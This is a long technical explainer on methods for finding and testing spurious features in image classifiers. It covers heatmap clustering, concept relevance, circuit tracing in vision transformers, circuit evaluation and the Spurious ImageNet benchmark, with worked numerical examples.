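The deep network's heatmaps marked the horse and the rider's knees, not the hurdles, even though both classifiers recognised more of the horses in pictures with hurdles. Photographers tend to take jumping horses from the front, and that view probably made the horses easier to recognise. A real difference in accuracy on a subgroup can therefore suggest that a classifier uses a feature, such as the hurdles, when it doesn't.

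The deep network also had a fault, in the class "aeroplane". It required square pictures, so the researchers had filled out the others by repeating the pixels at their edges. In aeroplane pictures this usually produced plain blue bands, which the network had learned to use as evidence of an aeroplane. The researchers had missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand, but SpRAy put the affected pictures in a separate group. Filling the strips with random noise lowered the "aeroplane" score more than any other filling they tried, and adding sky-blue strips to pictures without an aeroplane raised it.

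### When groups reflect position

SpRAy found two groups of horse pictures with a watermark, one in portrait format and one in landscape. It probably separated them because the watermark fell in different grid cells after the heatmaps were resized to the same shape. SpRAy compares heatmaps cell by cell, so it can split one strategy into two groups, or miss a strategy whose evidence appears in different places from picture to picture.

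In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) clustered pixel heatmaps from a ResNet-50 trained on ISIC 2019, a collection of about 25,000 skin-lesion photographs. They examined only the class "melanoma" so that the groups would not simply separate diagnoses. Some of the pictures contained a ruler, and the researchers had added a black circle to others to imitate the view through a microscope. Clustering grouped the pictures with the black circle, which always surrounds the lesion, but left those with rulers scattered across the whole map.

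They then clustered the pictures by the relevance of each channel in a late hidden layer. A channel is a set of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different places in the picture. For each channel they kept only the highest relevance, discarding where in the picture it occurred. The pictures with rulers now formed a group.

Medical scans allow another solution because, unlike photographs of hummingbirds, they can be aligned to a common layout. *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) warps the heatmaps of brain scans to a standard brain before clustering them, so that each region is in the same place in every heatmap.

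Clustering in a hidden layer can still miss a fault. In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) trained networks to estimate children's ages from X-rays of the hand. Radiologists place a lead letter "L" beside the hand to mark the side of the body. Because the dataset's makers had scaled all the hands to a similar size, the letter looks larger next to a younger child's hand, and the network used it to estimate age. No SpRAy group corresponded to the letter. Clustering, like principal component analysis, can miss evidence that is equally strong in nearly every picture.

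Very rare evidence is hard to isolate for a different reason. If every heatmap links to its six nearest neighbours, a group of six or fewer must have links to heatmaps outside it, so it can't be completely disconnected from the rest. Delzer and Bender show that SpRAy separated zeros recognised by colour from zeros recognised by shape in an easy case, where half the pictures of the digit zero were red. In their 2026 reproduction study, however, SpRAy struggled with more complex features and with very small minorities.

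Someone also has to interpret the groups, because an unusual one may reflect a valid strategy that the network rarely needs, such as recognising an uncommon form of a disease. It can take a medical specialist to tell. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, a 2025 paper, reduces this work by comparing a network's neurons with lists of expected and spurious concepts. For skin lesions, the spurious concepts include rulers, band-aids, ink markers and hair.

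A control can show whether a method reports evidence that the network doesn't use. *ICON decomposition* (2026) tests its own measure of concept importance this way. It audits a skin-lesion network on pictures that contain microscope circles, although the network was trained without any. The circles' correct importance is zero no matter how many of the pictures have one, so any other result is a false alarm.

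### Crediting concepts as well as pixels

Concept relevance propagation, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, addresses the question of what the network recognised. It runs layer-wise relevance propagation but lets the points pass through only one chosen channel, or a few, in a hidden layer:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ∈C (zᵢⱼ / Σₘ zₘⱼ) · Rⱼ

where C is the set of chosen channels. The result is a heatmap for those channels alone, and its total says how many points they contributed to the class score. Repeating this for the most relevant channels splits one heatmap into several.

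The method shows what a channel responds to by displaying the pictures in which the channel was most relevant to a prediction. It is more common to display the pictures that activate the channel most strongly, but these can be less informative. In one network, the pictures that most strongly activated several channels suggested that they responded to white strokes, while the pictures with the highest relevance showed that the network used these channels to detect written characters.

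In a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a spotted woodpecker, the ordinary heatmap mainly marked the head. The separate heatmaps showed one channel each for red spots and black eyes on the head, two for dots on the body, and one for elongated dots and stripes on the wings, with the dotted texture contributing most.

Examining channels also exposed the letter "L" in the hand X-rays, which SpRAy had missed. But it takes more time, because a person has to look at example pictures for each channel.

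### Modelling the usual patterns of a class

With concept relevance, an inspector can describe each prediction by a list ν of the points that every channel contributed. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, use such lists to work out which combinations are normal for a class. They compute the list for every training image of class k and fit a Gaussian mixture, a sum of several bell-shaped distributions:

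pₖ(ν) = Σᵢ λᵢ · N(ν; μᵢ, Σᵢ)

Each distribution has a weight λᵢ, a centre μᵢ and a spread Σᵢ. The centre, called a prototype, represents one typical strategy. For a new picture, a low value of log pₖ(ν) means that the network reached its prediction in an unusual way, even if the label is right. The difference ν − μᵢ shows which concepts contributed more or less than usual.

In one example, the network correctly labelled a flamingo, but the prediction was slightly less typical than most. The water in the picture had contributed more than usual and the red colour less. The closest prototype represented flamingos standing in water.

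The ImageNet class "carton" shows why an inspector should examine the prototypes as well as the exceptions. When Dreyer and colleagues gave the class one prototype, its most characteristic concept was a grey Chinese watermark that covers many of the training pictures, so a prediction based on the watermark counts as normal. They also found a group of pictures of cats sitting in cartons among the training pictures far from the prototype. The network was using features of the cats as evidence for "carton". When they gave the class more prototypes, one of them represented these cat pictures.

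A strategy with a low likelihood is rare but not necessarily wrong. In the invented hummingbird example, a single prototype might assign 3.0 points each to the beak and the wings and none to the feeder. The picture of the blurred bird, with 0.6 points each for the beak and the wings and 4.8 for the feeder, would then stand out. If the mixture also had a prototype for birds at feeders, the same picture would not stand out.

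Prototypes distinguish similar classes much better when they are built from relevance instead of activations. In one test, Dreyer and colleagues built one prototype for each of eight related animal classes and checked how often held-out pictures matched the right one. Depending on the network, 56% to 71% matched when the prototypes used relevance from the basic propagation rule, compared with 25% to 42% when they used activations.

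The method needs enough pictures to estimate the spreads, and the inspector must choose the number of prototypes. More prototypes show finer distinctions, but they vary more between fits to different parts of the data. A faulty class can also make strange pictures look normal. One network labelled a blurred picture from an unrelated dataset "Windsor tie", and the method accepted this as typical. Many training pictures of ties had low resolution, so the network had learned to treat blur as evidence for the class.

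### Concepts that serve several classes

A channel can be spurious for several classes at once. Achtibat and colleagues began with one ImageNet picture of a safe that had a watermark across the middle. Six channels were especially relevant in the watermarked region. The researchers switched off the region's 20 most relevant channels one after another and found that the watermark had helped the network recognise the safe, but that the network could do so without it.

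They then chose one of the six, channel 361, and searched for the classes in which it was most relevant. Pictures of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers had similar watermarks, and the network also used the channel to recognise these classes. Many of the marks were so faint that a person could easily overlook them. Inspecting only "safe" would have missed that the fault affected at least five other classes.

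The network also used channel 361 for a puma's whiskers and for spider webs, where the thin white lines are part of the object. Removing the channel altogether could therefore worsen predictions for classes where the network uses it correctly.

A band-aid in a skin-lesion picture can affect several classes differently. In the 2023 study by Pahde and colleagues, both concept relevance propagation and SpRAy showed that a network was using band-aids as evidence. The researchers cut band-aids out of some photographs and pasted them into test pictures. The network's accuracy fell from 80.1% to 71.5%, and two other networks lost about five and seven percentage points. The pasted band-aids may have caused some of this loss by covering part of the lesion.

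In this dataset, band-aids appear mostly beside benign lesions, so a network can learn to use them as evidence that a lesion is benign. The resulting mistakes occur on images from other classes, just as water jets made a network label fountains "fireboat". The most dangerous mistake would be labeling a melanoma benign because there is a band-aid beside it. After finding a suspicious concept in one class, the inspector should therefore check which other classes' scores it raises or lowers.

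## Tracing the route a class takes through the network

A feature in the last hidden layer can seem to represent part of the class object even though the network computes it from spurious evidence. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes an example in a vision transformer that classifies ImageNet pictures. For one photograph of a freight car, a feature near the end of the network responded to freight cars. Three features one layer earlier fed into it, responding to containers, wheels and graffiti. An inspector who read only the final layer would see a "freight car" feature raising the "freight car" score and find nothing wrong.

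Tracing a class means working backwards from the class score to the earlier parts of the network that contributed to it. This produces a class circuit, the small set of connections that is enough to recognise that class. In the same study, a picture of a Granny Smith apple first activated features for green colour, then one for round shapes, then one for round fruit, and finally one that responds only to Granny Smiths. Pictures of the same class shared more of these features in later layers, so the route for each class is distinct mainly towards the end of the network.

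### Early attempts to isolate a path

In *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Yu, Qin and Chen (2018) tried to extract the path for each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. They used VGG-16, an older network design, and kept its early layers whole because all classes need them. In the last six convolutional layers, they ranked the channels by how active they were on pictures of the class and how strongly they affected the class score. They kept the top 10%, or 52 of 512 channels, without retraining the network.

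On average, these paths accepted 98.6% of the pictures of their own class, which was enough to recognise it, but they also wrongly accepted 11.0% of the others. With 1,000 test images per class, a path would accept about 986 pictures of its own class and 990 from the other nine classes combined, so about half of the pictures it accepted would be from the wrong class.

A path can also reproduce a class score without having taken part in the original computation. Suppose a neuron receives +2 from one neuron and −3 from another. The sum is negative, so it outputs 0. If a pruning program removes the neuron that sends −3, the output rises to 2, and a neuron that was inactive on the original picture now contributes to the score.

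Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) showed in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* that this happens in practice. For each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, they searched for small sets of neurons that preserve a VGG-16's response to that picture. They deliberately designed one pruning program to go wrong, and about 69% of the neurons it selected had been inactive in the full network. The figure was about 8% for an earlier published method, and higher when that method started from random settings.

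As a remedy, they select neurons by their contribution to the response:

c = | a · ∂s/∂a |

Here a is the neuron's activity and s is the class score. An inactive neuron has a = 0, so it can't be selected. To check the result, they restricted the network to the selected neurons and synthesised a picture that maximised the restricted network's response. For a photograph of figs, the neurons selected by contribution produced a picture of figs, while most of the pruned paths produced something like noise.

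Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to vision transformers in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*. They look for the set of neurons, one per layer, that jointly has the most influence on the prediction. Pictures of the same class tended to share a path, and similar classes had similar paths. A list of neurons still doesn't show which neurons pass information to which others.

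### Removing connections one at a time

*Seeing Through Circuits*, published in April 2026, traces connections with a method called Vi-CD. A vision transformer consists of attention heads, which move information between patches of the picture, and MLP blocks, which process each patch separately. Each component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which all later components read. A connection is what one component contributes to the input of a later one.

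Vi-CD tests connections by activation patching, which means running the network on one picture while replacing some of its internal numbers with those from another picture. The steps are:

1. Collect 128 pictures of the class that the network labels correctly.
2. Make a copy of each picture in which a program has cut out the object and filled the hole with plausible background.
3. Run the network on both versions and store what every component contributes.
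4. Choose one connection and replace what it carries with the value from the copy without the object.
5. If the class score hardly changes, leave the replacement in place, which removes the connection from the circuit. Otherwise restore the original value.
6. Repeat this for the other connections, then measure accuracy with only the remaining ones carrying information from the original picture.

During the search, the input to component v is therefore

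input(v) = Σᵤ [ iᵤᵥ · rᵤ(x) + (1 − iᵤᵥ) · rᵤ(x̃) ]

where x is the original picture, x̃ the copy, and rᵤ the contribution of component u. The switch iᵤᵥ is 1 if the connection is still in the circuit and 0 if it is not. Suppose the class score is 9.00 and the threshold is 0.05. If patching one connection lowers the score to 8.98, Vi-CD removes that connection. If patching the next one lowers the score to 8.40, Vi-CD keeps it.

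The replacement values come from a matching picture because setting a connection to zero could give later layers a combination of numbers that no real picture produces. The final check uses accuracy instead of the class score, so the search isn't judged by the quantity it optimised.

On ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, the circuits contained fewer than 10% of the connections and still classified pictures of their class almost perfectly. The best competing method, which estimates each connection's effect from gradients, needed about ten times as many connections for similar accuracy. Vi-CD is slower because it must test every connection at least once.

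Like the 98.6% from 2018, this accuracy covers only pictures of the target class, so it doesn't show how often the circuit would accept pictures of something else. The researchers did find that combining the circuits of two classes produced a classifier that could tell the two apart.

They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections in both by the number in at least one. Related classes overlapped more than unrelated ones. The circuit for Pembroke corgis overlapped much more with the one for Cardigan corgis than with the one for revolvers, and the revolver circuit overlapped most with those for rifles.

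Circuits traced for the same class from different samples of pictures overlapped by only 0.6 to 0.8. For two circuits of the same size, this means that 75% to 89% of the connections in one also appear in the other. The researchers attribute the differences to redundancy in the network. When two connections carry the same information, Vi-CD can remove the one it tests first but must then keep the other. Small differences between samples can change which connection it keeps.

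Overlap increased steadily as the number of pictures rose from 8 to 128, and connections from attention heads were the least stable. An inspector should therefore trace a class several times and rely mainly on the connections that recur.

### Choosing pairs that expose the background

Vi-CD screens out background shortcuts by design, because its paired pictures have the same background. If a picture shows a hummingbird at a feeder, the feeder is still there after the program paints out the bird. A connection that carries only evidence about the feeder has the same value in both pictures, so patching it changes nothing and Vi-CD removes it. The researchers say they want circuits to reflect the object.

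The "hummingbird" circuit can therefore consist entirely of connections about the bird even if the network relies heavily on feeders. An inspector can't rule this out from the circuit's accuracy, because the removed connections still carry values from the copy, which contains the feeder. The feeder can therefore still raise the class score from outside the circuit.

Different pairs would expose the shortcut:

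| First picture | Second picture | What the remaining connections carry |
|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird at a feeder | Same picture, bird painted out | Evidence from the bird |
| Hummingbird at a feeder | Same picture, feeder painted out | Evidence that the feeder adds to the bird |
| Feeder without a bird | Same garden, feeder painted out | Evidence that the feeder supplies by itself |

The third pair is the most relevant to harmful spurious features, because there is no bird to make the feeder redundant. But the inspector must already suspect the feeder in order to paint it out.

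An experiment in *Seeing Through Circuits* suggests that such pairs would work. CLIP often misclassifies a picture if someone writes the name of another object on it. The researchers paired each picture that had writing on it with the same picture without the writing, so the circuits now traced the effect of the words. Suppressing that effect along the circuits' connections lowered the success rate of large-text attacks from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Suppressing it along random sets of connections of the same size reduced the attacks' success much less.

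### Reading connections between concepts

Vi-CD can show that a certain attention head matters to a class without showing what that head responds to. The cross-layer transcoder that Chen and colleagues used in September 2026 traces connections between recognisable concepts. Unlike an ordinary sparse autoencoder, it learns to imitate the MLP blocks, using the concepts in one layer to help predict the outputs of that layer and all later ones:

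zˡ = φ(Eˡ · xˡ), ŷˡ = Σₘ≤ₗ Dᵐ⁻ˡ · zᵐ

Here xˡ is the input to the MLP block in layer l, and ŷˡ is the predicted output. E and D are the learned weights for reading and writing concepts. Dᵐ⁻ˡ writes from layer m to layer l, and φ sets weak concepts to zero.

To measure how strongly concept s feeds into a later concept t, the method adds up what s writes to the layers in between and compares the sum with what t reads. This gives a raw weight w, which depends only on the transcoder and not on any picture. Some raw weights are large even though the two concepts are almost never active together, so the researchers multiply by how often both are active:

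weight(s → t) = P(s and t both active) · w(s → t)

They tested these weights on 50 random ImageNet classes. For each class, they took the ten concepts with the largest weights and set each one to its average value. DINO in the table is a vision model trained without labels.

| Accuracy after replacing | CLIP | DINO | Transformer trained on ImageNet labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 76% | 70% |
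| Ten random concepts | 66% | 73% | 66% |
| Top ten by full weight | 22% | 62% | 44% |
| Top ten by raw weight | 48% | 67% | 60% |
| Top ten by joint activity alone | 50% | 72% | 62% |

In all three models, the full weights identified the concepts that mattered most, though the margin was smallest for DINO. Differences of a few points mean little here, since replacing random concepts raised CLIP's accuracy by six points.

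### Testing the rule for spurious concepts

Chen and colleagues flag a concept as spurious when it has a strong connection to the class but shows little activity in pictures of that class. This rule found two known faults, graffiti for freight cars and feeders for hummingbirds, but two classes are too few to show how many faults it misses or how many false alarms it raises.

The rule's two conditions are also in tension, because the connection weight already includes how often the concepts are active together. If the feeder concept is active in 15% of the relevant pictures and the beak concept in 90%, the feeder needs a raw weight six times as large to get the same full weight. A rare concept with a moderately strong connection will probably not stand out.

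At the other extreme, some spurious concepts appear in most pictures of a class, so they would count as genuine evidence under the rule. Examples are the players and rink that networks use to recognise a puck, and the water around snorkels. The researchers reduce this problem by counting how often concepts occur in class pictures from three collections instead of ImageNet alone. This should help with quirks of a single collection, such as the Chinese watermark on ImageNet's carton pictures, which is probably rare elsewhere. But it can't help with snorkels, because people photograph them in water for every collection.

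The rule could also flag part of the object. If a bird's spread tail appears in only a few pictures but is strong evidence for the species, the tail meets both conditions. A person therefore has to check both the concepts the rule flags and those it classifies as genuine.

### Switching off background concepts on Waterbirds

In a second experiment, the researchers used concept circuits to make a classifier rely less on backgrounds. They trained a final layer on CLIP's features for Waterbirds, the test set in which most waterbirds appear on water. They traced one circuit from training pictures with water backgrounds and another from those with land backgrounds. Concepts in both circuits probably described the birds. The researchers replaced the concepts found in only one circuit, which probably described the background, with their average values.

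| What the researchers changed | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% | 48% |
| Background concepts from the transcoder | 95% | 71% |
| Land-related words chosen by a person (SpLiCE) | 97% | 60% |
| Background concepts from a BatchTopK autoencoder | 97% | 56% |
| Background concepts from an ordinary sparse autoencoder | 99% | 53% |
| Random active concepts | 100% | 22% |

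The rise from 48% to 71% is 11 points more than the next best method achieved. But the comparison covers only the two groups on land. Any change that made the classifier predict "waterbird" more often would also raise the last column and lower the one before it. The random replacements appear to have caused the opposite shift. Accuracy on landbirds over water would help show whether there was a general shift towards "waterbird", because such a shift would lower it.

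The method also needs training pictures sorted by background, so it tests a suspicion the inspector already has. Chen and colleagues add that transcoders capture attention only indirectly and that their graphs don't fully establish cause and effect.

### Tracing one picture through every layer

The study with the freight car, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, traces concepts through a single picture. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and looked for connections between features in neighbouring layers. They estimate the importance of a connection from feature u to feature d as

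importance(u → d) = (effect of d on the class score) · (effect of u on d) · (u − u′)

where u′ is the feature's median value over the dataset. Suppose a graffiti feature has the value 4 and its median is 0. If each point of it adds 0.5 to the "freight car" feature, and each point of that adds 0.8 to the class score, the connection is worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.6 points.

The method selects the most important features in the last layer, then the features in the layer before that contribute most to those, and so on back to the first layer. This takes a few seconds per picture. To check a circuit, the researchers set everything outside it to its median and measured how much of the class score survived:

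faithfulness = (score with the circuit − score with no circuit) / (full score − score with no circuit)

Averaged over circuits of different sizes, faithfulness was 94.1% for the transformer trained on ImageNet labels, compared with 30.2% for random circuits. The same procedure applied to neurons instead of autoencoder features reached 61.4%. A second test, which removes the circuit, was much less informative because removing random circuits destroyed 78.1% of the score, compared with 99.6% for the traced circuits.

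The researchers then examined seven ImageNet classes with known spurious features. For each class, they traced one picture that contained the spurious feature, keeping three features per layer, and a person identified the spurious one. They switched off that single feature and measured how well the class score separated real pictures of the class from spurious-only images, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

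| Classifier | ImageNet accuracy | Separation from spurious-only images |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.9% | 0.854 |
| One feature per class switched off | 84.8% | 0.904 |
| SpuFix, which analyses all training pictures of the class | 84.8% | 0.917 |

A feature found in one picture gave about four fifths of the improvement that SpuFix achieved. This is good evidence that the traced features affect the score well beyond the picture they came from, but weaker evidence that the method can discover unknown faults, because the researchers knew which classes and pictures to use. A random hummingbird picture will usually show no feeder, so its circuit can't reveal one. It would be better to start with a picture that an earlier step has singled out, such as one from an unusual group of heatmaps.

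### Circuits that reproduce only the correct answers

Researchers usually test a circuit by checking whether it preserves the network's performance, but a circuit can pass that test without explaining the network's mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) studied this in language models. One task was to complete sentences such as "Katie and Vanessa went out, and Vanessa gave a bone to", where the right answer is "Katie". The team measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the model, separately for cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong.

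With everything outside the circuit set to its average, four kinds of circuit reproduced 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's correct answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. Each answer was a choice between two names, so a circuit that failed to reproduce an error gave the right answer. Because the model was wrong on fewer than 1% of the test sentences, a circuit could agree with it more than 99% of the time without reproducing any of its errors.

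The rarity of errors doesn't fully explain why circuits usually reproduce them less well than correct answers. On a set of science questions, one circuit reproduced 80.3% of the correct answers but 54.4% of the wrong ones, even though 38% of the examples used to find it were errors. Errors also tend to be close calls, which a small disturbance can reverse. Comparing them with equally close correct answers narrowed the gap on some tasks, but a gap remained on the sentence task. In one setting on a task about program code, a circuit reproduced errors slightly better than correct answers.

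The parts missing from a circuit can be found. Adding 63 attention-head positions to one circuit raised the share of errors it reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, while its agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 points. Random additions of the same kind typically raised the share of reproduced errors to 29%.

Image circuits may well have the same problem, since Vi-CD traces a class using only pictures that the network labels correctly. The circuit for "fountain" describes how the network recognises fountains, but may not explain why it labels some fountains "fireboat". To explain those errors, an inspector should trace the "fireboat" score on the misclassified fountains. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting agreement separately for correct and wrong answers, at several circuit sizes, and counting an error as reproduced only if the circuit gives the same wrong answer as the network.

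### Matching features that have no effect

Circuits made of concepts also depend on whether those concepts affect the network's output. Researchers often say that a sparse autoencoder has recovered a feature if one of its latents points in nearly the same direction as the feature. Bal (2026) tested this criterion in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, using a tiny artificial network whose features were known exactly. The network represented 22 of its 32 features, and the autoencoders had a close match for each of those 22.

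In a poorly trained autoencoder, 17 of the 22 matching latents (77%) were never active when their feature was present, so switching them off changed nothing. A well-trained one had 2 such latents (9%). Better training doesn't remove all such cases. A network with too little room may store two features as opposite directions, and the usual measure of similarity ignores the sign. One latent then counts as a match for both features, although it can respond to only one of them.

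Bal also tried 83 concepts on an autoencoder for the language model GPT-2. Only seven had a close match, and one of those had no effect. Seven matches are too few to estimate a rate for real models. Still, an inspector might find a latent that matches the direction for "feeder", switch it off, see no change in the "hummingbird" score, and wrongly conclude that the network doesn't rely on feeders. The inspector should first confirm that the latent is active on pictures of feeders.

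### Guarantees of stability

Since circuits for the same class can differ, it helps to know which parts would remain if the pictures changed. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a voting procedure that works with any circuit-finding method. The procedure makes many random subsets of the class pictures, deleting each picture with probability p, and finds a circuit from each subset. It includes a component in the final circuit if the component appears in more than a share τ of these circuits, and excludes it if it is missing from more than that share. Otherwise the procedure abstains and leaves the component out.

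For every component that is in or out, the researchers prove that the decision stays the same after up to r changes to the collection of pictures, where adding, removing or replacing a picture counts as one change:

r = ⌊ log(1.5 − τ) / log p ⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, log 0.55 / log 0.9 is 5.7, so the guarantee covers five changes. With p = 0.5, it covers none. A useful guarantee therefore requires deleting most of the pictures each time, which makes each circuit less reliable. The guarantee also holds only with a chosen level of confidence, because the number of votes is finite.

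For "African crocodile", the procedure kept neurons that responded to teeth and left out an unstable neuron that responded to birds, presumably because few of the pictures contained a bird. The resulting circuit was 94% accurate. In tests on several networks and on unusual or corrupted pictures, certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones and used up to 41% fewer neurons.

The procedure removes accidental evidence that depends on a few pictures, but it can keep a spurious feature that appears in many. A feeder is visible in about 200 of ImageNet's 1,300 or so hummingbird training pictures. A random tenth of the pictures will nearly always include around 20 with feeders, so if the feeder neuron is influential enough to enter one circuit, it will probably enter almost all of them. Anani and colleagues' guarantee would then certify the neuron as part of the "hummingbird"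 circuit. An inspector can expose it by tracing the class once from pictures with a feeder and once from pictures without one, then examining the components that appear only in the first circuit.

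## Testing whether the suspected feature really drives the class

The methods described so far only produce suspicions. Many of them examine a substitute network, and even a feature found in the right network may have little effect on its predictions. A link between a feature and accuracy can also be misleading, as with the hurdles in the horse pictures. To find out whether a feature drives a class, an inspector has to change the network's input and measure how the class score changes.

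The table lists four ways to do this, from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Test | Example | What a clear effect shows |
|---|---|---|
| Disturb the region | Add noise to the feeder | The score depends on something in that region |
| Remove the feature | Paint out the feeder and leave the bird | The feeder helps the network recognise the bird |
| Add it to other images | Put a feeder into a picture of another class | The feeder can outweigh evidence for that class |
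| Show it alone | Photograph a feeder without a bird | The feeder triggers the label by itself |

The invented example from the first section shows why removing the suspected feature isn't enough. The "hummingbird" score was 6.1 with both bird and feeder, 2.5 without the feeder, and 3.1 without the bird. If no other class scores more than 2, removing the feeder leaves the label unchanged, and an inspector who looks only at labels will conclude that the feeder doesn't matter. But the feeder alone also produces the label "hummingbird". It is therefore better to record class scores as well as labels, and to test the feature without the object whenever possible.

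### Adding noise to a region

Singla and Feizi tested their spurious features by disturbing them. For each class and feature, they took the 65 training images of the class in which the feature was strongest. They then added random noise where the feature's heatmap was bright:

x′ = x + σ · (z ⊙ m)

Here x is the picture, z is random noise, and m is the heatmap, scaled between 0 and 1. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel, so the picture stays the same wherever the heatmap is 0. The strength σ was 0.25, at which a person can still recognise what the picture shows.

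In the class "band aid", where fingers are a spurious feature, adding noise to the regions of two spurious features, one at a time, lowered a standard ResNet-50's accuracy by 43.1 and 41.5 percentage points, or 28 and 27 of the 65 images in each test. For "drake", noise on spurious regions such as the water lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise on parts of the bird lowered it by at most 4.6.

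These comparisons are not entirely fair, because the heatmaps of spurious features often cover more of the picture, so the test adds more noise to it. Singla and Feizi therefore repeated the test for some classes with stronger noise on the core regions, so that the total noise was about the same in both cases. They describe the trends as similar, but the results differ from class to class. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

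| Class | Noise on core region | Noise on spurious region | Noise on core region, total amount matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lycaenid (a butterfly) | 3.1 | 43.1 | 16.9 |
| Ringlet (a butterfly) | 0.0 | 36.9 | 7.7 |
| Ostrich | 0.0 | 20.0 | 6.2 |
| Jacamar (a tropical bird) | 0.0 | 21.5 | 38.5 |
| Coucal (a relative of the cuckoo) | 0.0 | 27.7 | 41.5 |

For the butterflies and the ostrich, the spurious region still matters more after matching. For the jacamar and the coucal, the order reverses.

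The noise test also fails to separate core regions from spurious ones overall. Singla and Feizi tried four standard networks at several noise levels, and accuracy fell by similar amounts whichever kind of region the noise covered. They conclude that the networks don't distinguish between the two. Another possible explanation is that noise anywhere in a picture disturbs these networks. Adding the same amount of noise to a region that contains neither the object nor the suspected feature would help tell these explanations apart.

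Neuhaus and colleagues add that the test doesn't show whether a feature is harmful, because the object is still in the image. A large drop for one class is a good reason to continue with the stronger tests, but it doesn't show that the classifier would label fingers without a plaster "band aid".

### What masking leaves behind

Singla and Feizi avoided covering a region with black to remove a feature because standard networks have not been trained on pictures with black patches. If accuracy falls, the cause may be the missing feature or the unfamiliar patch.

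Masking can also leave information behind. If an inspector blacks out a hummingbird along its outline to test the effect of the feeder alone, the picture contains a black shape with a beak and wings. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that the network can still use this shape. A black rectangle hides the outline, but it may also cover much of the surroundings, including the feeder. Precise masks also require someone to mark the object's outline in every picture.

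An image-editing program can fill the hole with plausible background instead, as in the paired pictures for tracing circuits. This avoids the black patch, but the result depends on what the program paints. The choice of filling can change the result greatly, as it did for the strips at the edges of the aeroplane pictures. An inspector who removes a feature should therefore try several fillings and trust an effect only if it appears with most of them.

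Adding a feature causes similar problems. A pasted band-aid may cover part of a skin lesion, and a pasted object may have unnatural edges or lighting. For a fairer comparison, the tester can also paste a patch of the same size that lacks the suspected feature, such as plain skin.

### Real pictures of the feature alone

Neuhaus and colleagues collected real photographs that show the spurious feature but not the class object, so they did not need to edit images. Their dataset, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 of these photographs for each of 100 features, one feature per class. The features came from the principal components of the class score described earlier.

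They searched OpenImages, a public collection of about nine million photographs. For each feature, a program sorted the photographs by how much the component contributed to the class score in the robust network. The researchers kept a photograph only if it met two conditions:

- Two people agreed that it showed the spurious feature and no object of the class.
- At least two of four chosen networks assigned it to the class. One was the robust network, and the other three were ordinary ones.

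A network that doesn't rely on the feature should give these pictures a low probability for the class, and real pictures of the class a high one. The score measures how well the two groups separate. It is the area under the curve, or AUC, which equals the share of pairs in which the real picture gets the higher probability:

AUC = (pairs won by the real picture + half the ties) / all pairs

As before, 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is random guessing. In an invented example, two classifiers give these probabilities for "hummingbird":

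| Classifier | Photographs of hummingbirds | Photographs of feeders alone | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.40 | 0.80, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.83 |
| B | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 | 0.90, 0.85, 0.75 | 1.00 |

Four hummingbird images and three feeder images make 12 pairs. For classifier A, the hummingbird images at 0.70 and 0.40 both score below the feeder image at 0.80, so 10 of the 12 pairs are ranked correctly and the class score is 0.83. In the real test, each class has 50 validation images and 75 spurious-only images, which make 3,750 pairs. The network's overall score is the average of the 100 class scores.

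Classifier B gets a perfect AUC even though it labels all three feeders "hummingbird", since each has a probability above 0.5. The AUC compares probabilities between pictures and doesn't measure which label each picture gets. In practice, the large network ConvNeXt-L had an AUC of 0.93 for "quill", but it gave that label to more than 70% of pictures that showed handwriting and no quill. For "puck", its AUC was 0.69 and it mislabelled every spurious-only image. An inspector should therefore report both the AUC and the share of spurious-only images that get the class label.

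A score below 0.5 means that the network usually predicts the class more confidently from the spurious feature alone than from the real object. The robust network scored 0.25 for "band aid", 0.28 for "flagpole" and 0.33 for "bookshop".

### The 2023 scores

Neuhaus and colleagues scored several dozen networks in 2023. The table gives the lowest and highest average score for each of the main kinds of training data. All the networks choose among the usual 1,000 classes, except those trained on ImageNet-21k alone.

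| Training data | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, adversarially robust networks | 0.630 | 0.651 |
| ImageNet, ordinary networks | 0.748 | 0.882 |
| A billion Instagram pictures, then ImageNet | 0.850 | 0.872 |
| LAION-2B (pictures with captions), then ImageNet | 0.858 | 0.912 |
| ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.845 | 0.921 |
| JFT-300M (about 300 million pictures) and ImageNet | 0.875 | 0.924 |
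| ImageNet-21k alone | 0.808 | 0.951 |

More accurate networks tended to score higher, but there were large exceptions. A ResNet-101 was more accurate than a ResNet-50 (82.8% versus 81.2%) but scored lower (0.748 versus 0.851).

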